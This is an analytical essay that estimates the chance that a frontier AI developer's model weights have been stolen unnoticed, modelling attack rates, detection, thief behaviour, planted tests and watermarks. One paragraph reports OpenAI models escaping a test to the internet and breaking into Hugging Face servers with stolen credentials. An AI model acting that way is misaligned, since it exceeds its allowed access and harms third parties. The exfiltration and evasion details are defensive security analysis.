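Because Dean's levels require a 95% chance of stopping an attempt, a developer below level 3 would lose its weights in more than 5% of OC3 attempts. If crime syndicates, industrial spies or insiders made two attempts a year, π over two years would be at least 18% before adding any risk from states. The 5% depends on the judgement that the developer is below level 3, which isn't based on any published test. The rate of two attempts a year is again invented.

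Sources agree more about state attackers. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the consultancy Gladstone AI concluded in April 2025 that neither data centres nor the AI labs were secure enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing weights. RAND had written a year earlier that no one could yet achieve SL5. A top-priority state operation seems more likely to succeed than fail. For a standard state operation, which is far more common, estimates of a 10% and a 50% chance of success both look defensible.

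#### What happened at comparable companies

Espionage against other technology companies shows that s is not close to zero, even at firms with good security. In Operation Aurora, which is widely attributed to China, attackers used targeted phishing to seek the trade secrets of Google and other leading American companies. Other attackers infected the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky. RAND gives both as examples of methods that have worked. Thiergart adds the 2024 case of a Chinese engineer at Google who left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

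We can't calculate a success rate from these cases, because all of them succeeded and nobody has published the number of similar operations that failed. The stolen files were also much smaller than a frontier model, since 500 documents would fit on any memory stick.

### Compromised insiders

Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the American staff with privileged access are compromised, rising to a peak of 1% in 2026. He chose 0.5% because it roughly matches the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. At that rate, a group of 1,000 people with privileged access would include about five who are compromised, and the chance of at least one would exceed 99%.

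Dean defines a compromised employee as one who is leaking sensitive information to the other side, as a spy or under coercion. He defines privileged access by reference to a few kilobytes of secrets about algorithms, which a person can memorize. An employee could meet both definitions without taking the weights, so the presence of such an employee would not make it nearly certain that the weights had been stolen.

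The missing quantity is the yearly chance that a compromised employee also takes the weights. If it were 2% (an invented figure), five such employees would add 0.2 expected thefts over two years, and π would be 18%. If it were 0.2%, π would be 2%. An intelligence service might well protect a source who could be useful for years rather than risk copying a terabyte of data, which is a reason to prefer the lower figure. But it might also decide that a sufficiently capable model is worth losing a source for.

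The 0.5% is also uncertain in both directions. It counts only spies who were eventually identified, so the true share on the Manhattan Project may have been higher. The share at AI companies may be lower, because the project was a wartime weapons programme and foreign governments may not yet have put as much effort into recruiting people at AI companies.

### Why attempts might be rare

So far the evidence suggests that a determined state could probably succeed. There are four reasons to think that few have tried.

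Attackers have other things to steal besides model weights. A state's operations also have to cover foreign governments, armed forces and every other industry, and even within an AI company the weights may not be the best target. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that algorithmic insights can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. These insights are valuable too. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Dean thinks a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get important insights. The availability of other targets probably lowers λ, but by an unknown amount. Weights can also reveal some of the algorithms behind them, so a thief who takes the weights may get both.

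The files are also large, which RAND expects to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. Dean compares stealing one kilobyte of secrets with stealing two terabytes of weights, each within a month. But two terabytes a month averages only about 6 megabits per second, roughly the rate of one high-definition video stream. Size therefore hinders theft mainly when a developer restricts outgoing traffic. Dean calls such restrictions the main challenge in reaching level 3, and expected companies to start on them only in 2026. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work at all.

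A stolen model also loses its value quickly. IAPS's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites expert estimates that Chinese AI is only seven to ten months behind American AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the Stanford AI Index for a performance gap of about 3 points in 2026, down from 17 in 2023. A standard state operation can take a year, and by then developers in the thief's own country might have caught up with the target model. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone would plan an operation around one released model, but a weaker reason to doubt theft in general, because an intruder with lasting access can take whichever model is newest. IAPS argues that unreleased models are the most worth protecting, and by the same reasoning they would have a higher λ than released ones.

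Finally, there are cheaper ways than theft to get a similar model. Anyone can download strong open-weight models for free, and distilling a closed model doesn't require its weights. CNAS (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, adds that distillation saves Chinese developers scarce computing power, and that once one of them has absorbed the gains, others can distil from its model. By contrast, America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from an advocacy group that wants a tougher American response, treats distillation campaigns as part of an escalation that could lead to worse.

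The substitution argument seems stronger, at least for a company that wants a competitive product, because distillation can give it much of what it wants without a break-in. The argument could fail if American developers found a way to block distillation. Being able to distill a model also does little to deter a criminal who wants to extort the developer, or a state that wants to study how the original model behaves.

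These arguments leave a wide range for π. Someone persuaded by all four might assume one serious attempt every five years with a 5% chance of success, which gives a π of 2% over two years. Someone who thinks several states want the weights badly might assume four attempts a year with a 25% chance of success, which gives 86%. Both sets of figures are illustrative. The low figure is right only if states have almost ignored some of the most valuable files in the world. The high figure implies an average of two thefts per developer in two years, even though the thieves had easier ways to get much of the benefit.

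### Why zero confirmed thefts can't settle the rate

It would be simpler to estimate the rate of theft from the record, as insurers estimate the rate of house fires by counting fires. The count of confirmed thefts at frontier developers is zero.

If something has not happened in N years of observation, the 95% upper bound on its yearly rate is about 3/N, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. At a yearly rate of r, the chance of no events in N years is exp(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. Cook's blog post about absent evidence shows how informative a zero can be. If researchers test 10,000 tumours and find a mutation in none of them, the uncertainty about its frequency is around 1 in 10,000, compared with around 1 in 100 if they find it in 40% of them.

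Suppose the record covers 20 developer-years, such as five developers for four years each. The upper bound is then 3/20, or 0.15 thefts a year per developer, which would limit π to 26% over two years.

But the record contains only visible thefts. These occur at a rate of λs(1 − m), where 1 − m is the chance that a theft comes to light, so the 0.15 bound applies to that product, not to λs. If only one theft in ten becomes visible, the bound on all thefts is 1.5 a year per developer. A developer could suffer three thefts in two years without contradicting that bound, and π could be as high as 95%, so the record would rule out almost nothing that anyone believes.

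The example of two attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success, implies 0.2 thefts per developer-year. If every theft were visible, the chance of seeing none in 20 developer-years would be only 2%, and we could reject the example. If one in ten is visible, the chance of seeing none is 67%, so we should expect that result.

The empty record still changes the estimate slightly. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.02 thefts a year. If one theft in ten is visible, the empty record lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 41%. If every theft were visible, the probability would fall to under 3%. We therefore need to know how visible thefts are before we can learn the rate from the record.

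A reader of Cook's post objected that astronomers had gone centuries without finding a new planet in our solar system even though there were more to find. Cook replied that the rule of three assumes that the method of observation doesn't bias the data, and gave planets around other stars as an example. The first ones astronomers found were all huge, but nobody concluded that small ones were rare, because the telescopes of the time could detect only huge ones. But if the first thousand had all been smaller than Earth, that would have been good evidence that giants were rare.

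Thefts by amateurs are probably the easiest to notice. If half of them become visible, the upper bound on their rate is 0.3 a year, which is low enough to be informative, but if one state theft in a hundred becomes visible, the bound on state thefts is 15 a year, which is too high to be useful. The empty record is therefore some evidence that amateurs and careless criminals rarely succeed, but almost no evidence about states, which account for most of the expected thefts in the table above.

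A model from 2022 was worth much less to a thief than one from 2026, so the earlier of the 20 developer-years are weak evidence about the current rate of theft. The developer-years are also not independent observations, because developers share software, suppliers and cloud providers.

### Expert judgements and counting the silence twice

Another shortcut is to use expert judgements, and some published ones are alarming. War on the Rocks (2025), an online magazine on defence, describes the Gladstone report as documenting Chinese intelligence capabilities that "probably already provide access" to important secrets, including model weights. It attributes the report's detail to extraordinary inside access. Taken literally, "probably" puts the chance that China can get at some developer's weights above 50%. The quote doesn't establish whether anyone has used that access to take a complete copy,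 or which developer is exposed.

More seriously, a judgement like this is not a prior. The people who made it knew in 2025 that nobody had confirmed a theft, and presumably took that into account. Using their figure as π and then lowering it for the silence would count the same evidence twice.

The size of this error depends on m. Suppose an expert today puts the chance that a developer's weights have been stolen at 20%. If a theft would stay silent 90% of the time, the expert's prior must have been about 22%, and a second adjustment would lower the 20% only to 18%. If a theft would stay silent 20% of the time, the prior must have been 56%, and a second adjustment would give less than 5%. Two experts who both say 20% may therefore have started from very different priors, and we can't recover those priors without asking each expert how likely a theft is to stay silent.

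Forecasts avoid part of the problem because they concern years in which thefts could not yet have been reported or gone unreported. Dean reports an anonymous poll at AI security workshops that asked security professionals whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. He describes the result as a "strong consensus" and takes it as a sign that security is far from adequate against states. People who attend such workshops may worry more than most about theft, but they also know more about how AI companies protect their models.

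Turning a forecast like this into a prior for the past requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. Suppose, for illustration, that the typical answer was 80% for the five years from 2025 to 2029. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of a theft in the first two years would be 47%. If the risk doubled each year as models became more valuable, it would be 14%. The second pattern is closer to Dean's scenario, in which China first steals a leading American model in early 2027. Both figures are for a theft from at least one frontier developer in the United States, so the probability for a particular developer should be lower. A prediction market on whether a company will announce a theft would need further adjustment, because it prices the announcement rather than the theft.

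Experts who have seen years without a confirmed theft may expect fewer in future, so even their forecasts may partly reflect silence. It is safer to ask them separately for λ, the number of serious attempts a developer like this one probably faces in a year, including those that nobody notices, and s, the share of those attempts that its defences would fail to stop. The experts can draw on the record of other developers, as long as they allow for thefts that stayed hidden. They should leave out this developer's own silence, because it enters the calculation later, through m.

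## The chance that a developer detects the theft

How strongly a developer's silence suggests that its weights weren't stolen depends heavily on d, the chance that the developer, or someone investigating on its behalf, notices a completed theft. The detection rates that companies usually measure differ from d because they also count attacks the companies stopped.

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts on a developer's weights. The developer notices and stops 60 of them, the other 40 succeed, and it later finds out about four of those. Its security team could accurately report that it detected 64% of attempts. But d counts only successful thefts, so it is four out of 40, or 10%. If we ignore thieves who expose themselves, a theft then has a 90% chance of staying silent. Starting from a prior of 30%, silence lowers the probability of theft only to 28%. Someone who mistakenly used the 64% would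 put the chance of silence after a theft at 36%, and would lower the probability of theft to 13%.

The gap also arises with other numbers. Attempts often succeed because nobody noticed them in time, so the completed thefts are mostly the work of the attackers who are hardest to notice. Better security can even lower d. Suppose the developer improves until it stops 80 of every 100 attempts and later discovers one of the 20 thefts. Its detection rate rises to 81%, while d falls to 5%. The developer is still much safer, with 19 undiscovered thefts instead of 36, but this is because the prior is lower, not because the absence of evidence is more informative.

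### A fixed chance of discovery each day

The simplest model of detection assumes that someone has the same chance, p, of noticing the thief every day. The thief gets through one day unnoticed with probability 1 − p and through T independent days with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. The chance of detection is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

At 1% a day, this is about 10% over 10 days and 63% over 100 days.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to thieves who copy weights out over a network. The paper assumes a p of 0.1% a day, a figure that was not measured and that it describes as "highly situational". At that rate, the chance of detection is 10% over 100 days and 1% over 10 days, so a shorter transfer is less likely to be detected.

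Their calculation applies to the prior, though. In their model, a theft fails if the defender notices it before the transfer ends, so detection lowers s, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The same formula gives d only if T counts the days after the theft on which someone could still discover it. The daily chance of detection is probably lower in that period, because the copying is over and the intruder may have left. A developer that relies on live alarms and never reviews its records has a d close to zero, except for thefts that it notices in progress and fails to stop.

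A constant p also fits the evidence badly. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers intrusions that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated in 2025. Its figures imply a daily chance of discovery of about 7% in the first week and under 1% after the first month. The later figure would be even lower if the report included intrusions that nobody ever found.

One possible reason for the fall is that intruders become quieter once they have settled in. Another is that some intruders are clumsier than others and are caught early. Suppose that half of all thieves are clumsy, with a p of 5%, and half are careful, with a p of 0.1%. If every thief had the average p of 2.55%, the developer would have a 92% chance of detecting a theft within 100 days. With the mix, it would catch 99% of the clumsy thieves and 10% of the careful ones, or about 54% overall. Almost everyone still undetected after 100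 days would be a careful thief, so another 100 days would add little to the chance of detection.

The daily chance of detection also depends on what the thief is doing. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores that a more active attacker might be easier to notice. The formula still shows how d changes with time, but a single p taken from average intrusions will overstate d for the thieves who matter most.

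### Who discovers intrusions

Victims themselves found 52% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). Outsiders such as the police or security companies alerted the victim in 34% of cases. In the other 14%, the attackers announced themselves, typically with a ransom note. Mandiant puts the share that victims found themselves at 6% in 2011, 62% in 2017, 37% in 2022 and 43% in 2024.

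A warning from the police fits best under d, but a ransom note belongs under r, the chance that the thief's own conduct exposes the theft. Someone who wants to keep a stolen model secret won't send a ransom note. Victims found 60% of the cases that attackers didn't announce.

Neither the 60% nor the 52% is a valid estimate of d, because incident statistics omit intrusions that nobody found. If there were as many undiscovered intrusions as discovered ones, victims would have found 26% of the total, and if there were nine times as many, victims would have found 5%. Counts of discovered intrusions can't show which ratio is closer to the truth. These statistics also count intrusions rather than thefts. Mandiant identified evidence of data theft in only 40% of its investigations, and in the others the intruders may have taken nothing or may have left no evidence of what they took.

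Microsoft's loss of a signing key shows that a rich company can miss the theft of a very valuable file. In 2023 a hacking group affiliated with China used the key to forge logins and read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official American inquiry, found that Microsoft had not detected the theft of the key. The State Department noticed the intruders in its email through an alert that its own staff had built, using a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. The alert had given false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but the staff investigated anyway.

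Microsoft then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group had got the key. Nine months later it still did not know how or when, and it had no logs of the theft. It suspected a link to a 2021 break-in but had no specific evidence of one. If that is right, the theft went unnoticed for about two years.

A thief can copy a key, like model weights, and leave the original in place. But these thieves had to use the key on Microsoft's systems, where a customer could see the results. Someone who steals weights can run them on machines for which the developer has no logs. The State Department's discovery therefore gives little reason to expect a developer to discover that its weights were stolen. However, terabytes of weights should be easier to notice than a tiny key as they leave the developer's network.

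Victims sometimes catch capable intruders. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its own models had reached the internet during a test and broken into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws. Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents detected and stopped the activity, and OpenAI's security team also noticed it. This is encouraging, although a spy has more reason to be patient than a model trying to cheat on a test.

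### Exercises with friendly attackers

Exercises solve the problem of missing cases because the organisers know about every intrusion, including those the defenders miss. Usually a red team, a group of friendly attackers, breaks into an organisation to see who notices.

In early 2023 a red team from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, imitated a state attacker and broke into a large civilian agency without giving the defenders notice. According to CISA (2024), the defenders had still not detected the operation after five months, when the red team told them about it. By then the team had full control of the civilian agency's Windows network. A bug in one of the team's tools had also sent 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic over the network in a single afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not flag it as unusual.

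Security software caught and quarantined several of the red team's tools, but staff did not always review its alerts as part of their daily routine. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange network behaviour without the security team knowing. The red team watched the investigation and moved its tools elsewhere. Unread alerts and suspicions that never reach the right people do not increase d.

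The red team also left the system logs intact so that the defenders could study them. A real state attacker might have deleted them, which would have made it even harder to find.

This was one exercise at one agency, and a leading AI company may well have better monitoring. A two-terabyte model is also 250 times as large as the 8 gigabytes these defenders missed, so they might notice its theft. But evidence about attackers who behave like states is rare, and this case suggests that the chance of detecting them, d, can be very low even when defenders have months to do so.

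More exercises of this quality would help, but few people can run them. *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, a summary from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), covers 49 assessments in the 2022 fiscal year. It reports that the Pentagon's ability to test itself against red teams portraying state attackers remains "limited" because of shortages of staff and resources. The following year, DOT&E again wrote that imitating increasingly advanced attackers would require more red-team resources. If the American military is short of such testers, AI companies probably are too.

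### How detection falls with the attacker's tier

More capable attackers are harder to stop and harder to detect afterwards. In Mandiant's data, espionage cases went undiscovered for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for all cases. The firm has seen spies and other long-term intruders remove traces of their activity, avoid custom malware, and imitate the tools a victim's staff use.

The defences that RAND recommends also suggest that d rises with the security level. A developer at level 1 or 2 keeps logs of access to the weights. RAND adds automated searches for anomalies and frequent checks for signs of an intruder at level 3, and hardware protection for the logs at level 4. In 2025 Thiergart and Dean both judged that most leading developers had not reached level 3. A developer at level 2 might log the theft and still miss it, because nobody systematically searches the logs.

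The table below repeats the attempts and expected thefts from the earlier example and adds a value of d for each tier. All the figures are invented.

| Tier | Attempts a year | Expected thefts in two years | d | Expected undetected thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 20 | 0.004 | 90% | 0.0004 |
| OC2 | 10 | 0.02 | 70% | 0.006 |
| OC3 | 2 | 0.12 | 40% | 0.072 |
| OC4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 15% | 0.17 |
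| OC5 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 3% | 0.058 |

Averaged over thefts, d is 24%. Averaging over attempts, most of which fail, would wrongly give 80%.

Silence also shifts suspicion towards states, which account for 64% of the expected thefts in this example but 74% of the undetected ones.

### What makes stolen weights easier or harder to notice

Model weights are in some ways harder to steal than emails, because the files are very large and the traffic around them is more predictable than on an ordinary office network. Brown and colleagues point out that a server running a model only takes in requests and sends out answers in a consistent format. Unusual behaviour should stand out more there, although the normal workload varies a lot, which makes small anomalies harder to recognise.

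Developers can add to these advantages. RAND recommends honeypots from level 3 upwards. These are decoys, such as a valuable-looking file that no employee has a reason to open, so an alarm from one is much more likely to be real. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes inference verification, which checks that a server's answers are ones the model would really have produced.

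#### Insiders and false alarms

Employees who work with the weights are harder to catch, because a theft can look like part of their job. Malicious insiders were behind 6% of the 2025 intrusions for which Mandiant could identify how the attacker got in. Most were North Korean IT workers who had taken jobs under false or stolen identities, and several went unnoticed for more than a year. Their main purpose was to earn money for the regime, so their cases are imperfect evidence about employees who steal files.

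False alarms also make theft harder to detect. If 1,000 employees each use the weights ten times a day, and an alarm wrongly goes off on one use in 1,000, the security team has ten false alarms to check every day. If the team makes the alarm less sensitive to save time, it will miss more thefts.

A developer can't judge its detector by the share of alarms that are real, because that share also depends on how common attacks are. Szolovits (1999) illustrates this in *Detectors should be characterized by likelihood ratios, not posterior probabilities* with a detector that is 100 times as likely to go off during an attack as at other times. For a student with a slow dial-up connection, whom few people would attack, an alarm means a 1% chance of a real attack. For a member of the IT staff whom hackers have just threatened, an alarm from the same detector means a 98% chance.

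To interpret the absence of an alarm, we need to know how often a theft sets none off, and neither the 1% nor the 98% measures that. A detector whose alarms are all real could still miss nine thefts in ten.

Szolovits also notes that the evidence from two detectors multiplies only if they work independently. Two independent alarms that each catch half of all thefts would together catch 75%, but two alarms that watch the same route out of the building might together catch only 50%.

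#### Copies in other places

Weights may be less well protected elsewhere than on the developer's own servers. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection, ranging from training to installations run by another organisation. It treats less secure copies and vendors with access as separate ways for an attacker to reach the weights.

Suppose a developer would detect 60% of thefts from its main servers but only 10% of thefts from a supplier's. If 70% of successful thieves take the supplier's copy, the overall chance of detection, d, is 25%. Improving detection on the main servers would raise d only slightly, and it could push more thieves towards the supplier.

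The developer may also be unable to check for a theft itself. In the Microsoft case, the Cyber Safety Review Board found that only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. Fireworks AI's customers similarly depended on Fireworks to notice intruders near their weights.

#### Logs that expire

A developer can detect an old theft only while it still has evidence of it. The agency in the CISA exercise kept its logs for 60 to 90 days. Microsoft's standard was to keep logs for 30 days, so the email intrusion may have begun before the date the company published. Mandiant calls 90 days standard but warns that this is too short to catch some intruders. Those who used one backdoor went undiscovered for 393 days on average.

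In the daily model, d has an upper limit if logs expire. Suppose, for illustration, that a completed theft has a 1% chance of discovery on each day that the logs survive and none afterwards. However long the developer waits, d cannot exceed about 26% with 30 days of logs, 60% with 90 days, or 97% with a year. Storage is cheap compared with training a frontier model, so keeping logs longer looks like one of the easier ways to make a lack of evidence more informative.

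Keeping logs for a long time helps only if they are intact. Mandiant has seen intruders clear system logs and disguise changes to files. It advises companies to send logs to a central store immediately and to set an alert for when logging stops unexpectedly.

### Estimating d with planted thefts

A developer can measure d instead of guessing it. It could have a trusted team copy a dummy file as large as a real model, without warning the security staff, and see whether they detect the copying within, say, three months. Suppose it runs this test ten times and the staff detect eight of the simulated thefts.

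The obvious estimate is 80%, but ten tests are few. If d has a particular value, the chance of eight discoveries and two misses is proportional to d⁸(1 − d)². With a uniform prior, which treats every value of d between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before the tests, we weight each value by that expression and take the average. For k discoveries in n tests, the result is

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

The estimate of d, the chance that the developer detects a theft, is 9/12, or 75%. There is a 95% probability that d lies between about 48% and 94%, so the tests make very poor detection unlikely but don't show whether detection is mediocre or excellent.

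Showing that d is high takes many more tests. Starting from the same prior, the staff would have to find 28 out of 28 planted thefts to be 95% sure that d is above 90%. A handful of successful exercises therefore can't support a developer's claim that it detects nine thefts in ten.

The prior also matters when there are so few tests. Someone who initially estimated d at about 10%, with as much confidence as ten earlier tests would justify, would raise the estimate to 45% after the same eight discoveries.

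The testers must be allowed to finish copying, because only completed attempts provide information about d. If the staff interrupt eight of the ten attempts, they have shown that they are good at preventing theft, but that leaves only two attempts for estimating d. Counting the other eight would be the same mistake as counting the 60 stopped attempts in the first example.

#### Thieves who differ from the testers

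The 0.75 applies only to thieves who behave like the testers. The defenders in the CISA exercise were used to catching their own organisation's red teams, which relied on particular methods. Attackers who used different methods got past nearly all of the detection. A Pentagon report that MeriTalk quotes similarly warned that military exercises without a fully representative attacker may leave network owners with "a false sense of confidence".

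If only a third of successful thieves resemble the testers, and the developer would detect 10% of the others, d is 32% instead of 75%. A hundred more tests with the same team would make the 75% estimate more precise but hardly improve the 32% estimate, because most of the uncertainty is about thieves whom the tests don't imitate. The developer would do better to hire a different team, preferably one with experience of state operations. Even that may not be enough for the top tier of attackers, because RAND expects them to have methods that outside experts don't know about.

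### Why uncertainty about d weakens repeated silence

When a single search finds nothing, only the average value of d matters. Suppose a developer's searches are either good, with a 90% chance of finding a theft, or poor, with a 10% chance, and we consider both equally likely. The average is 50%, so one search would have a 50% chance of missing a theft.

Suppose the developer runs five checks that are equally likely to be all good or all poor, and none of them finds anything. Good checks would all miss a theft with probability 0.1⁵, which is almost zero, while poor ones would all miss it with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. The average of the two is about 30%. With a prior of 30%, finding nothing in five checks therefore lowers the probability of theft to 11%. Using the average miss rate for each check would give 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and lower the probability of theft to 1.3%. That is too low because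 it ignores that if one check is poor, all five are.

This happens even if the checks are independent once we know how good they are. If a theft did occur, each check that misses it is a sign that the checks are poor, so the next one is less likely to detect it than the average suggests.

Planted tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the developer detects eight of ten planted tests, the average chance of a miss is 0.25, and the chance of five misses appears to be 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Allowing for the remaining uncertainty about d gives about 0.5%, nearly five times as much. Both figures again assume that the thief resembles the testers.

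A developer also can't treat a long period without detections as proof that its monitoring works. In the example with good and poor checks, five checks that find nothing lower the probability that the checks are good from 50% to 44%. The probability falls because good checks would have found any theft, while poor checks usually find nothing whether or not there was one.

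## The chance that the thief exposes the theft

A developer whose monitoring misses a theft may still learn of it from something the thief does. The chance of this, r, depends mainly on what the thief wants. Someone who steals weights to give them away exposes the theft by doing so, while a spy agency that wants a private copy has good reason to keep the theft secret.

| Thief | What would have to become visible | Who could see it |
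|---|---|---|
| Leaker who publishes | The files | Anyone |
| Criminal who extorts or sells | A ransom demand or an offer of sale | The developer or possible buyers, and sometimes the public |
| Company that serves the model | The model's answers | Its customers, and the developer if it can become one |
| State that uses the model privately | Talk or documents from inside the operation | Other countries' spies, or journalists |

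### Leakers

The Mistral leak that RAND cites came to light within days. On about 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and someone linked to it on the forum 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat, users soon noticed its high test scores and suspected it came from Mistral, partly because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of a customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* adds that Mistral seemed to have no plans to remove the files.

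For a thief who publishes a complete model, r is therefore close to 1, but it can be lower if nobody confirms where the files came from. *numbat*, a 2026 Hugging Face page by the anonymous user burner22, offered what it describes as an unfinished Anthropic model. The claim is unconfirmed, and the page's arguments for it are weak. One is a codename that, by the page's own account, had already leaked, so a hoaxer could have copied it. Another is that the files are consistent with one another, which a hoaxer could also arrange. Few outsiders could check whether the model works, because the page estimates that just holding the weights takes about 85 specialised chips. Anthropic could compare the files with its own.

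### Criminals

A criminal who wants a ransom has to convince the victim that the theft is real. This happened in public in August 2026, when a week of daily leaks from the video game Grand Theft Auto VI came with a manifesto and a memecoin (a joke cryptocurrency). Kapko (2026), in *The GTA VI leaks are breaking the internet*, reports that security researchers saw familiar extortion tactics with an unusually large audience.

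Mandiant found extortion in about three quarters of the financially motivated intrusions it investigated in 2025. Among all the intrusions with evidence of data theft, including those by spies, the share was 40%. Both figures probably overstate how often thieves reveal themselves, because neither includes thefts that nobody discovered. Extortion demands can also come late. In one campaign against users of Oracle's business software, the attackers broke in by August 2025 and emailed their demands in September.

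Many demands are private, so r can be much higher for the developer than for the public. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of criminals send a demand, half of the developers who receive one pay, and the criminals publish only if the developer doesn't pay. Then r is 80% for the developer and 40% for the public, leaving aside anything the developer chooses to disclose.

The chance that a sale exposes the theft is harder to estimate, because a seller might approach one buyer or a hundred. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests that a country might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, though he doubts that stolen weights have much financial value when open models are only a few months behind. He assumes that only countries in the race to build advanced AI would buy. If he is right, a seller would have few possible customers and wouldn't need to advertise widely.

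The thief who breaks in can sell the model to a different type of thief, and either one can then expose the theft. If the seller has a 30% chance of exposing it and the buyer a 4% chance, and the two are independent, r is 1 − 0.7 × 0.96, or about 33%. In ordinary cybercrime, too, one group often breaks in and passes the access to another. Mandiant puts the median time before this hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022.

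### Companies that serve the model

A company that sells access to a stolen model has to show the model's answers to customers, and the developer may be able to pose as a customer. Outsiders have already exposed a copied model in roughly this way. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes Llama3-V, a 2024 model that its makers had derived from another team's model without giving credit. Members of the public tested how it responded to particular queries, and the makers eventually withdrew it. The original model was open, so its weights weren't stolen, but the same kind of test could expose a theft.

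The thief's staff could also expose the theft. If each person who knows about it had a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year (an invented figure), independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be about 10% with ten people and 63% with a hundred. A company with many customers would probably have to tell more people about the theft than a lone criminal would.

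All this suggests a fairly high r for any company that openly serves a stolen model, but there may be few such companies. Banerjee argues that a thief couldn't make money this way, because the original developer has more computing power and could offer the same model more cheaply.

### States

A state that uses a stolen model privately doesn't have to reveal anything to outsiders, and it has good reasons not to. Banerjee points out that being caught would harm the state diplomatically, and that developers might respond to a theft by tightening security, which would make the next model harder to steal.

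The chance of exposure is still above zero, since a member of staff could defect or another country's spies could find out. If a hundred people know and each has a 0.01% chance of revealing the theft in a year, r is about 1% a year. The 0.01% is a guess, but it should be far lower than the figure for a company's employees, because intelligence services select and train people to keep secrets. If another country's spies found out, they might keep it to themselves or tell only the developer.

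### Why the type of thief matters

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a criminal or leaker has stolen a developer's weights, a 20% chance that a state has, and a 70% chance that nobody has. Suppose also that a theft by a criminal or leaker stays silent 10% of the time (m = 0.1), and a theft by a state 90% of the time (m = 0.9). Among 1,000 such developers, 890 would be silent.

| Hypothesis | Before silence | Silent developers | After silence |
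|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by a criminal or leaker | 10% | 10 of 100 | 1.1% |
| Theft by a state | 20% | 180 of 200 | 20.2% |
| No theft | 70% | 700 of 700 | 78.7% |

The total probability of theft falls from 30% to about 21%, and the state's share of it rises from two thirds to about 95%. The probability of a state theft rises slightly, from 20% to 20.2%, because silence mostly rules out the other thieves.

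Silence makes a hypothesis more probable if silence is more likely under that hypothesis than on average across all the hypotheses. Here the average is 89%, and silence has a 90% probability under state theft, so it makes state theft slightly more probable. Silence would count against state theft only if the m for state theft were below about 0.89.

A developer who used a single m for all thefts, the average here of 0.63, would still get the correct total of 21%. But the developer could think that every kind of theft had become less likely, when the kind it may fear most has not.

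The m of 0.1 for criminals and leakers, the chance that their theft stays hidden from the public, may be too low. If the developer detects 40% of their thefts and half of detected thefts become public, an m of 0.1 requires r, the chance that the thief exposes the theft, to be about 88%. That is higher than Mandiant's figures on extortion would suggest for criminals. With an m of 0.5, the absence of evidence lowers the total probability of theft only to 25%. The probability of a state theft is then 19%, nearly the same as with an m of 0.1.

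### Marks in the weights

Developers can raise r by marking their weights in advance. They can add a forensic watermark, which is a pattern in the weights that they can read from a copy of the files. They can also train the model to give a fixed answer to a secret prompt, called a trigger phrase.

Brown and colleagues tested a watermark that carries 128 bits, enough to record the time and the server that a copy came from. They spread it over randomly chosen weights in one layer of a model and added an error-correcting code, which can restore the message if some of the bits change. Computing the watermark took a tenth of a second on one A100, a data-centre chip. They then trained the marked model on another 1.2 million tokens, as a thief might do to adapt it. Fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the code recovered the message without errors.

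An owner who found this mark would have strong evidence of theft and would know where to start investigating, which is further than Microsoft got with its stolen key. But Brown and colleagues marked only one layer, assuming others would behave similarly, and didn't test whether a thief could remove the mark on purpose. The extra training was also light, using about 1/800 of the billion tokens they use elsewhere in the paper to restore a small model after heavy compression.

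An owner who has the suspect files may not need a mark. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares the weights of two models to test whether the models were trained independently. Its tests gave extremely strong evidence of a relationship for all 69 related pairs among 21 models. The tests count a model distilled from another as independent, so in principle they can distinguish a stolen model from an imitation, which is the hardest part of proving a theft.

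#### When the owner can only ask questions

Watermarks in the weights don't help the owner if the thief never releases the files. If the thief serves the model to customers, the owner can still try a trigger phrase. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) describes a test in which the owner sends the secret prompt to the suspect model and checks whether the reply begins with the planted answer.

An ownership test that relies on a single prompt and answer can fail if the thief has modified the model. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reconstructs the owner's signature from the answers to many natural-looking questions, so it can tolerate some failures. The signature survived further training, the removal of some weights, reduced numerical precision and merging with other models.

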